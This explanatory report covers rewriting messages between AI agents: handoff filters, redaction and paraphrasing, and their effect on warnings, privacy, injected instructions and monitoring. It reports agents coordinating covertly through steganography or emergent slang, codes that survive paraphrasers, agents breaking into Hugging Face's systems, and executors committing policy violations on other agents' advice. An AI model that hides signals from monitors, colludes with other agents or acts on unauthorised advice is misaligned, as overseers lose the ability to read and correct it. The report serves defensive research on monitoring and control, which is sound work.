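# Rewriting messages between AI agents: lost context, covert coordination and safety monitoring

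## Messages between AI agents and why operators rewrite them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, usually with tools such as email, a database or a program that runs code. Some companies have several agents work on one job and write to one another in ordinary language. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines such a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold information the others lack, and interact by sending messages or changing a shared environment. Whoever runs the system, called the operator, can have messages changed before they reach the receiver. The component that changes them, called the rewriter, is usually another language model.

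Rewriting a message can remove a hidden signal or a customer's address, but it can also remove a sentence that would have kept an agent from damaging a database.

### The agents and their handoffs

A small team of agents might maintain software for a client. The reviewer checks a proposed change for problems, the planner turns the reviewer's findings into a list of steps, and the executor carries them out. Only the executor takes actions that affect anything outside the system, such as sending a file or running a script on a live database. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain of work, in which each role builds on what the previous one established without repeating it.

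A handoff is the text that one agent passes to another so that the second can continue the work. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, uses the word for the transfer itself, in which one agent delegates a task and another takes over the conversation. By default, the new agent sees the whole conversation so far. The operator can set a filter, a function that takes this history and returns a changed version. The software includes a ready-made filter that removes every record of tool use.

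Sun and colleagues gave their executor much less information. It received the handoff, the goal of the task and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy record behind the reviewer's finding. This difference matters because an executor can find a warning that the planner left out only if it has the full history.

Messages can also change without a dedicated rewriter. A planner that folds a review into a plan, for example, is summarising the review. The receiving agent then tends to build on whatever it gets. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a handoff, unlike ordinary communication, passes on responsibility for what happens next as well as information.

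### Who reads a message

The obvious reader of a message is the next agent, the executor, which needs to be told what to do, what it must not do yet and whom to ask. A short message is enough if it includes all three.

A monitor is a person, classifier or model that reads messages or actions to detect unsafe behaviour. How the sender arrived at a step may be more useful to a monitor than the step, and odd wording that the receiver doesn't need can be evidence of unsafe behaviour. A monitor may also need material that the receiver should never see. For example, to catch an agent passing on a customer's address, the monitor has to be able to recognise the address.

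Investigators also need the agents' original messages after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. An investigator who has only a rewritten message cannot tell whether a mistake in it came from the sender or the rewriter.

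Records matter for routine work too. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for people and agents who share tasks, includes a handoff procedure for when a human operator's shift ends. The operator records the current status, the next action, anything blocking progress and the policy limits in force. The colleague taking over then accepts the handoff. The system keeps the handoff as evidence, but not informal chat notes.

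### One message, five treatments

Suppose the reviewer sends the following message about a migration, a script that restructures a live database:

> The migration may delete customer records. Do not run it until the database owner confirms a backup. Keep this out of the client report.

Short of passing it on untouched, an operator can treat it in five ways.

| Treatment | What it does | What the receiver might get |
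|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops the whole message | Nothing, or a bare notice that the system withheld something |
| Redacting | Cuts chosen words and leaves a visible gap | "The migration may delete XXXX. Do not run it until XXXX confirms a backup. Keep this out of the client report." |
| Sanitising | Removes or replaces content judged harmful, private or unauthorised | "The migration may delete some records. Do not run it until a staff member confirms a backup." |
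| Paraphrasing | Puts the whole message into other words and tries to keep its meaning | "Running the migration could erase customer records. Wait until the database owner has confirmed a backup, and leave this matter out of the client report." |
| Summarising | Replaces the message with a shorter account | "Migration ready. Some risk to data; backup to be confirmed." |

These versions are invented, and a careful rewriter could improve any of them. The sanitised one shows how an apparently sensible rule can misfire. A filter that looks for concealment could easily treat "Keep this out of the client report" as misconduct and delete it. It may be misconduct, since the client might well deserve to know, but then deleting the sentence destroys evidence that a monitor needs to see.

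Rewriting can easily distort or remove four parts of the message. One is the doubt, which rests on the single word "may". If the rewriter changes it to "will", the team may abandon a migration that is probably safe. If the rewriter leaves out the possibility of deletion and writes only that the migration "involves customer records", the team loses the warning. Shi and colleagues trace the general problem to handoffs, which record an agent's choice but not how close it was, so a near-tie can produce the same text as a confident judgement.

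The sentence that begins "Do not run it until" is a binding warning, meaning that it forbids an action until a named condition is met. A handoff can still mention the subject of such a warning but no longer forbid the action. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a reviewer finds that nobody has approved the release of a document to an outside party. The handoff still mentions the approval, but only as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether information is still available to the receiver and whether it still constrains what the receiver does. They found that summarised and re-planned handoffs often kept a topic but lost the constraint.

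The database owner is responsible for confirming the backup. A rewriter can lose this detail through a small change of grammar. "Wait until a backup is confirmed" would let the planner, or the executor itself, do the confirming, even though it reads like a faithful version.

Finally, the message includes an audience limit, which states who may be told a fact or where it may appear. "Keep this out of the client report" does not affect how to run a migration, so a rewriter that shortens the message for the executor has little reason to keep it. The worst outcome is that the rewriter keeps the fact but drops the limit, because a later agent may then put the risk of deletion into the client report in good faith.

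Sun and colleagues break a blocking condition into four fields: the instruction to stop, the condition that lifts it, the person with authority to resolve it, and a fallback, which is something the agent may do in the meantime. The reviewer's message had no fallback, so by this standard it was incomplete before anyone rewrote it. An executor under pressure to finish would have to find a fallback for itself.

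### Why operators rewrite

The reason most specific to multi-agent systems is to disrupt covert coordination, in which agents cooperate through signals that an ordinary reader would not notice, such as a code in their choice of words. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that such coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless conversation even to an observer who sees every message. Paraphrasing appeals to operators largely because it changes the wording of every message, so they do not have to detect the code first. It is less effective against signals based on what an agent chooses to mention.

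Outsiders can also plant instructions for AI systems in web pages or emails. An agent that reads such an instruction may treat it as part of its task and copy it into a message to the next agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list this spread from agent to agent among the threats that grow with the network. A rewriter can remove the instruction before the next agent receives the message.

They also list cascading privacy leaks. An agent that handles refunds may need a customer's bank details, but the agent that writes the monthly summary does not. Redacting the details from messages between the two agents keeps them out of the summary.

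Toxic content needs similar treatment. If a support agent quotes an abusive email in its notes, another agent may repeat the abuse in a reply to someone else.

Operators also rewrite messages to shorten them. A model can take in only so much text at once, and long histories cost money to process. Comments in OpenAI's code list removing older inputs as one use for a handoff filter. Cutting by age is simple but ignores importance, so a rule set at the start of a job may be among the first things removed.

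The last reason for rewriting messages is shorthand that people cannot read, which drew a good deal of attention in September 2026. Emergence, an AI lab in New York, had followed eight small populations of agents over days and weeks. Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied the spread of shared conventions for twenty years, discussed the results in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026). By Baronchelli's account, nobody instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, but agents in one simulated world began calling independent reviewers "cold hands", and agents in another used "the ledger remembers" to warn that past conduct would not be forgotten. Other agents picked up the phrases and soon used them without explanation.

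According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), the phrase "the ledger remembers" appeared more than 5,000 times. The article also quotes an Anthropic model's sentence, "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which apparently describes a document that improved with each of three independent reviews. A line from a DeepSeek model, "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted", is harder to understand, even for a reader who knows that the agents used "demurrage" to mean a tax on idle wealth.

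The agents used their slang openly, and an outsider would notice it at once without being able to follow it, so the headline's "secret codes" is an overstatement. The slang is still a problem for oversight. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), an account of early experiments in which agents developed their own language under pressure, gives two reasons: monitors cannot detect collusion or cheating in messages they do not understand, and a person cannot step in for an agent if the earlier exchanges are unreadable.

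It is less clear how common the problem is outside small experiments. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), Baronchelli and Henry Price traced new names through about 2.56 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Those that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which seem harmless. But a burst of new names also followed when agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a time when a monitor would badly need plain language.

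### Choosing what to keep

A rewriter that turns slang into plain English has to know what the slang means. If it sees "three cold hands" without knowing the group's history, it can only guess at the meaning or leave the phrase out. Every kind of rewriting has this problem, because the rewriter works from the message and its own instructions. It often cannot see the receiver's files and permissions, and it cannot predict what a monitor will later look for.

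Simple rules about which parts of a message can be cut are unreliable. The next agent may need a colleague's reasoning as well as its answer. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) collected 41,330 exchanges in which three agents worked on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and code. They sorted the content into five kinds: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer stands unchanged. They then masked one kind at a time. Performance fell significantly without the reasoning, and also without the verification.

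Verification appeared in roughly 30 to 44 per cent of responses when the agents debated, but in under 2 per cent in the simplest set-up, where agents without distinct roles answered in turn. A rewriter that keeps what is typical of a message would therefore tend to drop verification. The study covers only questions with a right answer, and its five kinds of content don't include warnings or audience limits, so it doesn't show how much a team loses when those disappear.

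The harm done by a cut also depends on what the receiver already has. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) includes some tasks in which the executor had a safe option from the start, and others in which only a message from another agent gave it the information it needed to act safely. It is impossible to tell from the message alone which situation the executor is in. Losing the reviewer's warning may do no harm if the executor can look up the backup rule itself, but otherwise the client may lose its records.

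The audience limit is harder still for a rewriter to handle, because the reader who needs it may not be the one who receives the message. The executor can run the migration without being told what belongs in the client report, but the agent that drafts the report on Friday needs that information. A rewriter that shortens the reviewer's message on Monday may have no sign that the drafting agent exists.

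## Whether to deliver, withhold or rewrite a message

The simplest way to handle a doubtful message is to block it, because the operator then doesn't need a rewriter or have to check its output. How safe this is depends on what the executor can do without the message, which Zhu designed SwarmSafe-Delta to measure. The experiment compares delivering the whole message with delivering nothing, so its results apply to blocking, not to paraphrasing or summarising.

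### An experiment on delivery alone

To isolate the effect of a message, Zhu ran the upstream agents once and froze the result. From that frozen state, the executor made its decision with the real message, with no message, and with a placebo (a neutral text in the same format). Its model, permissions and possible actions stayed the same. Comparing a team of agents with a single agent would not have isolated the message's effect, because a team also divides up roles, information and model calls.

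The executor chose one of three scripts: run a required check and then act, act at once, or do nothing. The experiment then replayed that script in two versions of the task that differed in a single fact, such as whether an approval existed. Acting at once complied with the policy in one version but broke it in the other, where the script that checked first could still finish the job properly. A program, not a language model, scored the resulting records against the policy.

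Zhu counted violations and safe completions in the forbidden version, and successes in the permitted version. Counting only violations would be misleading, because an executor that did nothing would commit none.

The main measure is a paired difference. One block is one task attempted by one model on one repetition. Within each block, the outcome without the message (1 for a violation, 0 for none) is subtracted from the outcome with it, and the results are averaged over all n blocks:

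> Δ = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Yᵢ,real − Yᵢ,hidden)

Yᵢ is the outcome in block i, so a Δ of 0.20 means 20 more violations per hundred blocks when the message arrives. Replacing the hidden condition with the placebo gives a second difference, which separates the effect of the message's content from the effect of receiving any text. Because every block appears on both sides of the subtraction, a hard task or a model prone to violations cannot bias the comparison.

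### When delivery harmed and when it helped

In 48 pairs of tasks, the executor had a safe script on its list from the start. In another 12 pairs, it could learn where to carry out the required check only from the upstream message. Four models each attempted every task five times. The table gives the results, which for the first setting come from teams of four agents.

| Setting and outcome | Real message | Placebo | No message |
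|---|---|---|---|
| Safe script available: violations | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Safe script available: success in the permitted version | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Necessary fact missing: safe completion | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% |

Where the executor could already act safely, delivering the message raised the violation rate by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 22.4) and by 16.4 points compared with the placebo. Teams of two did worse, with violations in 31.7% of blocks when the message arrived. But executors without a message also finished far fewer permitted tasks, so they committed fewer violations partly because they did less.

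In the other setting, delivering the message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 percentage points and cut violations from 10.0% to zero. When the message gave the wrong place to look, the executor completed the task safely in only one of 240 blocks, so the improvement depended on the information being correct.

The two results are consistent because the message could change different things in each case. A message can lead an executor to abandon a safe script it already has, whereas an executor that lacks a necessary fact cannot reliably finish safely until someone supplies it.

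These percentages don't estimate how often messages cause trouble in working systems, because Zhu wrote the tasks so that information would be present or missing. No independent person checked that the scenarios were realistic. The executor chose once and could not change course after a failed check. The 240 blocks in the second setting come from only 12 pairs of tasks. The gain in safe completion stays between 72.3 and 76.4 points when any one pair is left out, so no single pair drives the result, but this is little evidence about other tasks.

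An operator might want to withhold only the messages that a receiver doesn't need. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, tested a way to do this for question answering. Their system measures the receiver's confidence before the message arrives and skips the message if confidence is high enough. They used sample questions to set the threshold so that, with high probability, delivering the message would have changed the final answer in at most 5% of the skipped cases. If no threshold meets this limit, the system delivers every message. In a team of three agents, the system skipped the verifier on 39.9% of questions and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 points of accuracy that the verifier added.

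This is good evidence that the rule saves time on questions with short answers. Applying it to warnings would be risky, though, because an executor that was never told about the missing backup may be entirely confident that it should run the migration.

### What the coordinator recommended

Zhu also examined the advice in 959 frozen messages from the setting in which a safe script was available. The coordinator, the agent that wrote to the executor, had recommended checking first in 713 of them and acting at once in 219. Executors committed no violations when advised to check first, but did so in 218 of the 219 cases when advised to act at once. When neutral text replaced the messages, the first group of cases produced 39 violations and the second produced 21.

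So good advice prevented violations, and almost all the harm came from advice to go ahead. On these counts, replacing only the 219 "act at once" messages would have left 21 violations, whereas replacing all the messages left 60. But this calculation uses hindsight, while a filter would have to recognise the bad advice in advance, and advice to act at once is correct whenever the approval already exists.

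The models differed mostly in the advice they produced. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting at once in its 240 messages. Delivering those messages instead of neutral text raised success in the permitted version by 41.3 points and left violations unchanged. Qwen3 Next recommended acting at once in 78 of its 240 messages, and delivering its messages raised violations by 31.7 points. Because each model played both coordinator and executor, the experiment can't show whether a more cautious executor would have ignored Qwen's advice.

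The experiment did not include a rewriter, but its results imply that rewriting can make harmless advice dangerous. If a rewriter shortens "confirm the approval, then release the document" to "release the document", the advice becomes the kind that almost always led executors to commit a violation. The handoffs that Sun and colleagues studied lost conditions in much the same way.

Removing the message reduced violations from 22.7% to 4.2%. It prevented 209 violations but introduced 31 in cases that had none when the message was delivered. Delaying the message until after the executor had committed itself reduced violations to 1.7%, but by then the message could no longer influence anything. Zhu treats the delay as a check on timing. Some of the remaining violations are probably due to chance, since rerunning identical prompts changed the chosen action for 14 of 192 messages. Changing the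 sender's label made almost no difference to the violation rate.

All of these comparisons are exploratory, because Zhu designed them after seeing earlier results.

### Information without authority

An operator can also deliver a message without letting it authorise any action. The executor can then learn from another agent where the approval record is kept, but that agent's "go ahead" does not count as approval.

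The easiest way to do this is to instruct the executor. On a subset of 192 messages, Zhu told executors to treat recommendations as evidence without authority. Violations fell by 9.4 points, but success in the permitted version fell by 17.7. An instruction to check the prerequisites before choosing an action reduced both violations and success by 8.9 points. The second instruction seems to offer the better tradeoff, perhaps because it gives the executor something to do. Neither result is strong enough to justify recommending the wording for general use.

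Such instructions address what *AIRGuard* (2026) calls authority confusion, in which an agent treats content that an attacker has influenced as sufficient justification for an action with outside effects. For example, an email address in a document can be valid but belong to someone who should not receive the file. Checking that a rewriter has copied the address correctly would not catch this.

A firmer approach is to put the decision outside the language model. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates delivering a message, approving an action and carrying it out. An agent can forward "the $100 expense is approved" without having the right to approve expenses. In the paper's tests, the tool that would carry out the action, such as a payment tool, first checked for valid signatures. When the signatures were invalid, Llama 4 Maverick still requested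 the action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, against 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests because it was designed to reject any action without valid signatures.

Signatures show only that the right people approved a claim, so a false claim with enough valid signatures passes the check. A signature rule also doesn't help if a warning never reaches the people who sign.

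Zhu, Chen and colleagues compared delivery routes while holding the final message fixed, and none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined as at least 10 points with a confidence interval that excludes zero. When they let the agents along the route reword the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed a large effect. The effects varied by model. Under one approval rule, switching routes lowered wrongly executed actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 but raised them by 6.7 points for Llama. Route and wording changed together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of rewording, but they are still a reason to distrust a rewriter that has been tested with only one executor model.

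If messages cannot grant permission, the system has to keep the permission somewhere else. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two places to keep it, using 600 office tasks with no attacker. One defence checked every pending action against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The other passed a set of permissions from agent to agent, which each agent could narrow but not widen. It blocked so much necessary work that completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The first design also suits an operator who rewrites messages, because the user's request never goes through the rewriter.

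### Keeping the facts and regenerating the work

A message can contain both information the receiver needs and an instruction it must not follow. For example, a planner might tell a coding agent which interface to use, and an attacker might add an instruction to send the finished program's output to an outside address. Dropping the whole message would keep the coding agent from learning which interface to use. If the agent has already followed the attacker's instruction, asking it to try again with the message still in view could lead it to do the same thing.

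Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, propose a way to keep the interface and lose the instruction. Their method works as follows:

1. The system draws up a list of permitted effects, such as writing to one named file, from the user's task, a trusted store of evidence and the local policy. It does not consult the message.
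2. The coding agent writes a program with the message in view.
3. A checker outside the model releases the program only if it works and all its detected effects are on the list. Effects that the checker cannot identify count as forbidden.
4. If the program fails because of a forbidden effect, the system sets aside both the program and the message. It extracts the message's factual claims and keeps those that the trusted evidence supports.
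5. The coding agent starts again from the task, the list of permitted effects, the supported claims and a short reason for the rejection. The same checker examines the new program.

The fourth step sanitises messages unusually strictly. The system takes each supported value from the trusted store and discards the message's own wording, so a claim in the message serves more to identify a fact than to supply it.

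The benefit of selective regeneration depended on whether the coding agent needed the message. On standard programming problems, where it did not, retrying from the clean task worked slightly better than selective regeneration for two Qwen models. With Qwen3.5-9B and a single upstream agent, the clean retry produced correct and authorised programs on 85.37% of one problem set, compared with 82.93% for selective regeneration and 0.61% for retrying with the bad message still in view. The weaker Mistral-7B did best with selective regeneration.

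When the task left out a necessary detail that only the planner's message mentioned, selective regeneration led to higher task success than dropping the message in all six combinations of model and team structure. The largest gain was from 18.5% to 63.0%, and the smallest was from 28.5% to 30.5%. No attack succeeded in those trials.

Xu, Fan and colleagues also report a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers plant instructions in their data. Attacks succeeded in 2,239 of 2,240 undefended runs and in none with their method. The undefended set-up was probably faulty or very weak, which makes this difference less impressive. Even with no attack, the undefended agents completed only 9 of 120 tasks securely, compared with 88 for the defended ones, and a defence should not make agents nearly ten times better at ordinary work.

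The larger restriction is that the trusted store must already contain the fact. It can contain an interface specification, but it usually won't contain a reviewer's new suspicion that a migration may delete customer records, so the method would discard that suspicion as unsupported. It would keep the rule about confirming a backup only if somebody had written that rule into the policy. Selective regeneration is therefore reasonable for technical details that an operator can verify, but poor for doubts and new warnings. It also leaves the original message in view on the first attempt, so it does not protect against hidden signals between agents.

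### The multi-agent security tax

Defences against harmful instructions can also make agents refuse harmless requests from other agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker gave one agent a harmful instruction, which could spread through the team in altered wording. Some agents had general safety instructions, and others had a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. A passive defence taught an agent to refuse, and an active one also taught it to alert or steer the other agents.

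Robustness is the share of simulations in which the harmful outcome did not occur. To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues gave agents odd but harmless instructions and counted how often they complied. The averages over five models were:

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
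| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made the models much less likely to accept harmless requests, but vaccines did not. With safety instructions, one version of GPT-4o blocked every attack, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive instructions and to 16.7% with active ones. Both kinds of instruction lowered GPT-3.5's acceptance of harmless requests and its robustness to attacks.

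The models date from 2024 or earlier, and willingness to follow a strange request is only a rough measure of cooperation, because a team may work better if its members question such requests. None of the defences changed the messages themselves, so the drawbacks of paraphrasing every message can't be estimated from the table and need to be measured separately.

Better security does not always reduce performance on ordinary tasks. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 harmful and 42 ordinary browser tasks under different team structures. A single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks and 92.9% of the ordinary ones. A coordinator that handed out one step at a time completed 3% of the harmful tasks and the same share of the ordinary ones as the single agent. A coordinator with two specialists completed 38% of the harmful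 tasks and 95.2% of the ordinary ones, so an operator who compared only ordinary performance would have chosen it over the two safer designs.

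## Paraphrasing messages to suppress covert coordination

Agents that coordinate covertly may use steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that some forms of steganography leave no statistical trace. A monitor that only reads messages cannot catch those forms.

Paraphrasing may still disrupt such a signal. Suppose the sender's choice between two synonyms conveys something to the receiver. If another model rewrites the sentence, the receiver sees that model's choice of word, which is unrelated to the sender's reasons.

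Paraphrasing suppresses covert coordination only if the paraphraser's wording doesn't depend on the sender's. If the paraphraser replaced each phrase with its own fixed substitute, the sender's choice would still reach the receiver in a new form, and the receiver could learn to read it. A useful paraphraser either rewrites everything in one standard style or varies its wording at random.

### Wording, meaning and the limit on what paraphrasing removes

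The sender of a message chooses what to mention and how to word it. The reviewer in the migration example chose to raise the risk of deletion rather than, say, how long the script would take, and then chose "may delete" over "could erase". Paraphrasing changes the wording but is supposed to keep the content, so a signal in the choice of what to report can survive even a perfect paraphrase.

Motwani and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. In their model, the sender draws a fact from those it might report in its situation, and then draws a wording for that fact. An ideal paraphraser keeps the fact and draws a new wording without regard to the old one. The delivered text then depends on the sender's text only through the fact, so the receiver can learn no more from it than the choice of fact contained:

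> hidden capacity ≤ H(h(x)), where H(h(x)) = −Σ p(φ) log₂ p(φ)

Here x is the sender's situation, h(x) is the fact it draws, and p(φ) is the probability that it reports the fact φ. H(h(x)) is the semantic entropy, the number of bits of information carried by the choice of what to say.

Suppose a reviewer has found eight minor faults, all equally worth reporting, but has room for only one. It could describe each fault in four equally natural ways.

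| Choice | Options | Capacity before paraphrasing | Capacity after ideal paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fault to report | 8 | 3 bits | At most 3 bits |
| How to word it | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Both together | 32 | 5 bits | At most 3 bits |

Motwani and colleagues think that no sender could use all of the remaining capacity in practice. Sentences can be ambiguous, so the receiver will sometimes misjudge which fact the sender meant, and real methods of hiding information are imperfect. The options are also rarely equally likely. If reviewers report one serious fault 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, the semantic entropy is only about 0.56 bits. A reviewer that departed from those frequencies to convey more information would begin to look odd.

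However, agents may not need many bits. One bit is enough to signal "go ahead" or "wait", so an operator worried about such a signal can't rely on paraphrasing alone. Capacity also adds up over a conversation. Ten messages like the one in the table could carry up to 30 bits after ideal paraphrasing if the choices were independent.

The next step is to reduce the choice of content, for example by having the reviewer list every fault in a fixed order. This is harder for a rewriter to do than for the reviewer. Motwani and colleagues explain that an agent may report one job before another because of an event the rewriter cannot see, so the rewriter cannot tell an honest choice from a signal. If it changes the content anyway, the sender and receiver will have different accounts of what the sender said, which can disrupt their later work.

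### The 2023 measurements

The best-known figures for paraphrasing come from *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). Because the models of the time were poor at hiding information, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to do it. A program hid a random string of bits in a model's answer to a question, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder built for the scheme tried to recover the string. Roger and Greenblatt measured how much of the information survived and had GPT-4 rate the answer's quality with and without paraphrasing.

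Several schemes could hide multiple bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly a thousand characters). Only the schemes that lowered answer quality the most conveyed more than 1 bit after paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing reduced quality slightly for mathematics questions and by 8% for open-ended ones. The mathematics result may understate the loss, because GPT-4 judged how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct. The paraphraser could have introduced an error without affecting the score much.

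The average of 2 bits is also compatible with an occasional complete leak, which could be serious if the hidden content were part of a password. Roger and Greenblatt calculated capacity from how often the decoder recovered the whole string. By their formula, a 30-bit string that survives in one answer out of 20 counts as about 1.2 bits per answer.

The conclusion also assumes a second defence, which penalises answers that look abnormal. Some crude schemes added so much conspicuous material to an answer that the paraphraser could not determine whether it was safe to remove. The result may therefore not hold for an operator who uses only the paraphraser.

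Finally, the schemes could not adapt to the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt excluded tricks aimed at its particular weaknesses, reasoning that a developer could later train the paraphraser against them. This was reasonable for a first test, but agents that work together for weeks may have many chances to adapt.

### What later experiments found

In 2023 it was still unclear how easily language models would learn to hide information. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared a model's ability to pass on a hidden message it had received in its instructions with its ability to work through a hidden problem step by step inside text about something else.

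Models learned to pass on hidden messages from worked examples, from rewards and from imitation training. For most tasks, they learned hidden reasoning only from imitation training, and where they succeeded, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to pass on hidden messages. They learned hidden reasoning under all three methods on one task, whose answers contained many arbitrary choices. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model.

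This is reassuring for people who monitor a single model's reasoning but less so for operators of agent teams, because agents can coordinate covertly with only the easier ability.

Paraphrasing disrupts covert coordination when it begins after the agents have developed a code. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren et al., 2026) studied pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents in which the receiver had learned to tell which of four secrets the sender knew. When a paraphraser rewrote the final messages, the receivers' accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, where guessing would give 25%. But in three pairs whose messages the paraphraser rewrote from the first exchange, accuracy still reached 75 to 87.5%, compared with 100% in matched games without rewriting.

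This is probably because a code based on the original wording fails when the wording changes, whereas agents that have always communicated through a paraphraser can learn which differences survive it. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens. The paraphraser was also a Sol agent, so the result may not apply to one built on a different model. Still, identifying one of four equally likely secrets takes only 2 bits, so a paraphraser can remove most of a message's capacity and leave enough for the agents' purpose.

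### During training or only in use

An operator who trains agents can use a paraphraser during training or add one only at deployment. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) discusses this choice for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Much of the argument also applies to messages between agents.

Paraphrasing messages during training can keep the language readable. If a model starts using expressions that the paraphraser cannot interpret, the paraphraser garbles them, the model does worse at its task, and training pushes it back towards ordinary language. This could help with the slang that Baronchelli described, if the agents were still being trained.

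Training also rewards any covert signal that survives paraphrasing. Schulz cites experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which two models still colluded after being trained against a paraphraser meant to suppress their collusion. The experiments were designed to produce this problem and put strong pressure on the models. They show that an operator should not treat good results with the paraphraser used in training as proof that the messages contain no covert signals.

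Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one at deployment. If the model performs just as well with it, this gives some confidence that the model isn't relying on a code. If training without a paraphraser leads to a code, another option is to train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one, in the hope that a code that survives the first won't survive the second. These are proposals, and Schulz notes that few techniques in this area have been tested empirically.

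Most operators buy models that someone else has trained, so they can paraphrase messages only while the models are in use. The Sol experiment suggests that these operators face a similar problem, since its agents adapted even though their parameters were fixed. Changing the paraphraser between jobs might help for the same reason as changing it after training, but this too is untested.

### Every message or only some

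The usual reason to paraphrase only some messages is to limit delay. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 speeds, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output would add 50% to the time taken but only 5% to the price. Today's figures will differ, but paraphrasing still delays each message until another model finishes rewriting it.

Paraphrasing only suspicious messages defeats much of the purpose, because the operator then depends on detecting the signal. Paraphrasing fewer messages also gives less protection. In the earlier example, ten messages could carry 50 bits untouched and at most 30 after ideal paraphrasing. Paraphrasing only five of them leaves up to 40 bits.

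If the operator can paraphrase only some of the traffic, it is better to choose messages based on what the agents are allowed to know. Two agents with the same files and permissions have few secrets to pass to each other, though they could still coordinate an action. Messages between an agent with access to payroll records and one that writes to outside suppliers are a higher priority, and all of them should be paraphrased from the start of the job.

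Paraphrasing only a random sample of messages leaves most of them open to hidden signals, but it lets the operator compare how the team performs with the original and reworded messages.

Some parts of a message must not be paraphrased. A file path or account number is useless if reworded, and reworded code may stop working. Each exemption leaves the sender some choice over the exact text, which it could use to hide a signal. Exemptions should therefore be narrow, and where possible the exact value should come from a trusted record instead of the sender.

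### Which model should paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt argue for paraphrasing with a model weaker than the sender. A paraphraser that can read a hidden signal might preserve it, either because it treats the signal as part of the message's meaning or because it is colluding. A model too weak to understand the signal is less likely to preserve it.

A weak model can also preserve a signal by accident if it cannot change the text that carries it. A paraphraser may detect that an example in a technical message seems odd but fail to find another that fits. In code, it may be unable to tell which changes are safe, so it leaves the sender's choices in place. A weak model may also be unwilling to do the task. When an Anthropic researcher needed long passages of mathematical reasoning paraphrased in 2025, they had great difficulty getting the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to do it and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet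 instead.

The 2023 results give some evidence that the weaker model can paraphrase well enough. When GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased GPT-4's mathematical reasoning and could see the question, the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo in judged quality. They were also better than the reasoning GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote itself when given GPT-4's final answer as a hint. A paraphraser can apparently pass on an insight that it would not have reached alone. But the gap between these two models may have been unusually favorable for paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt warn that paraphrasing may lower quality too much if the best model in use becomes far more capable than the best model an operator can trust not to hide information.

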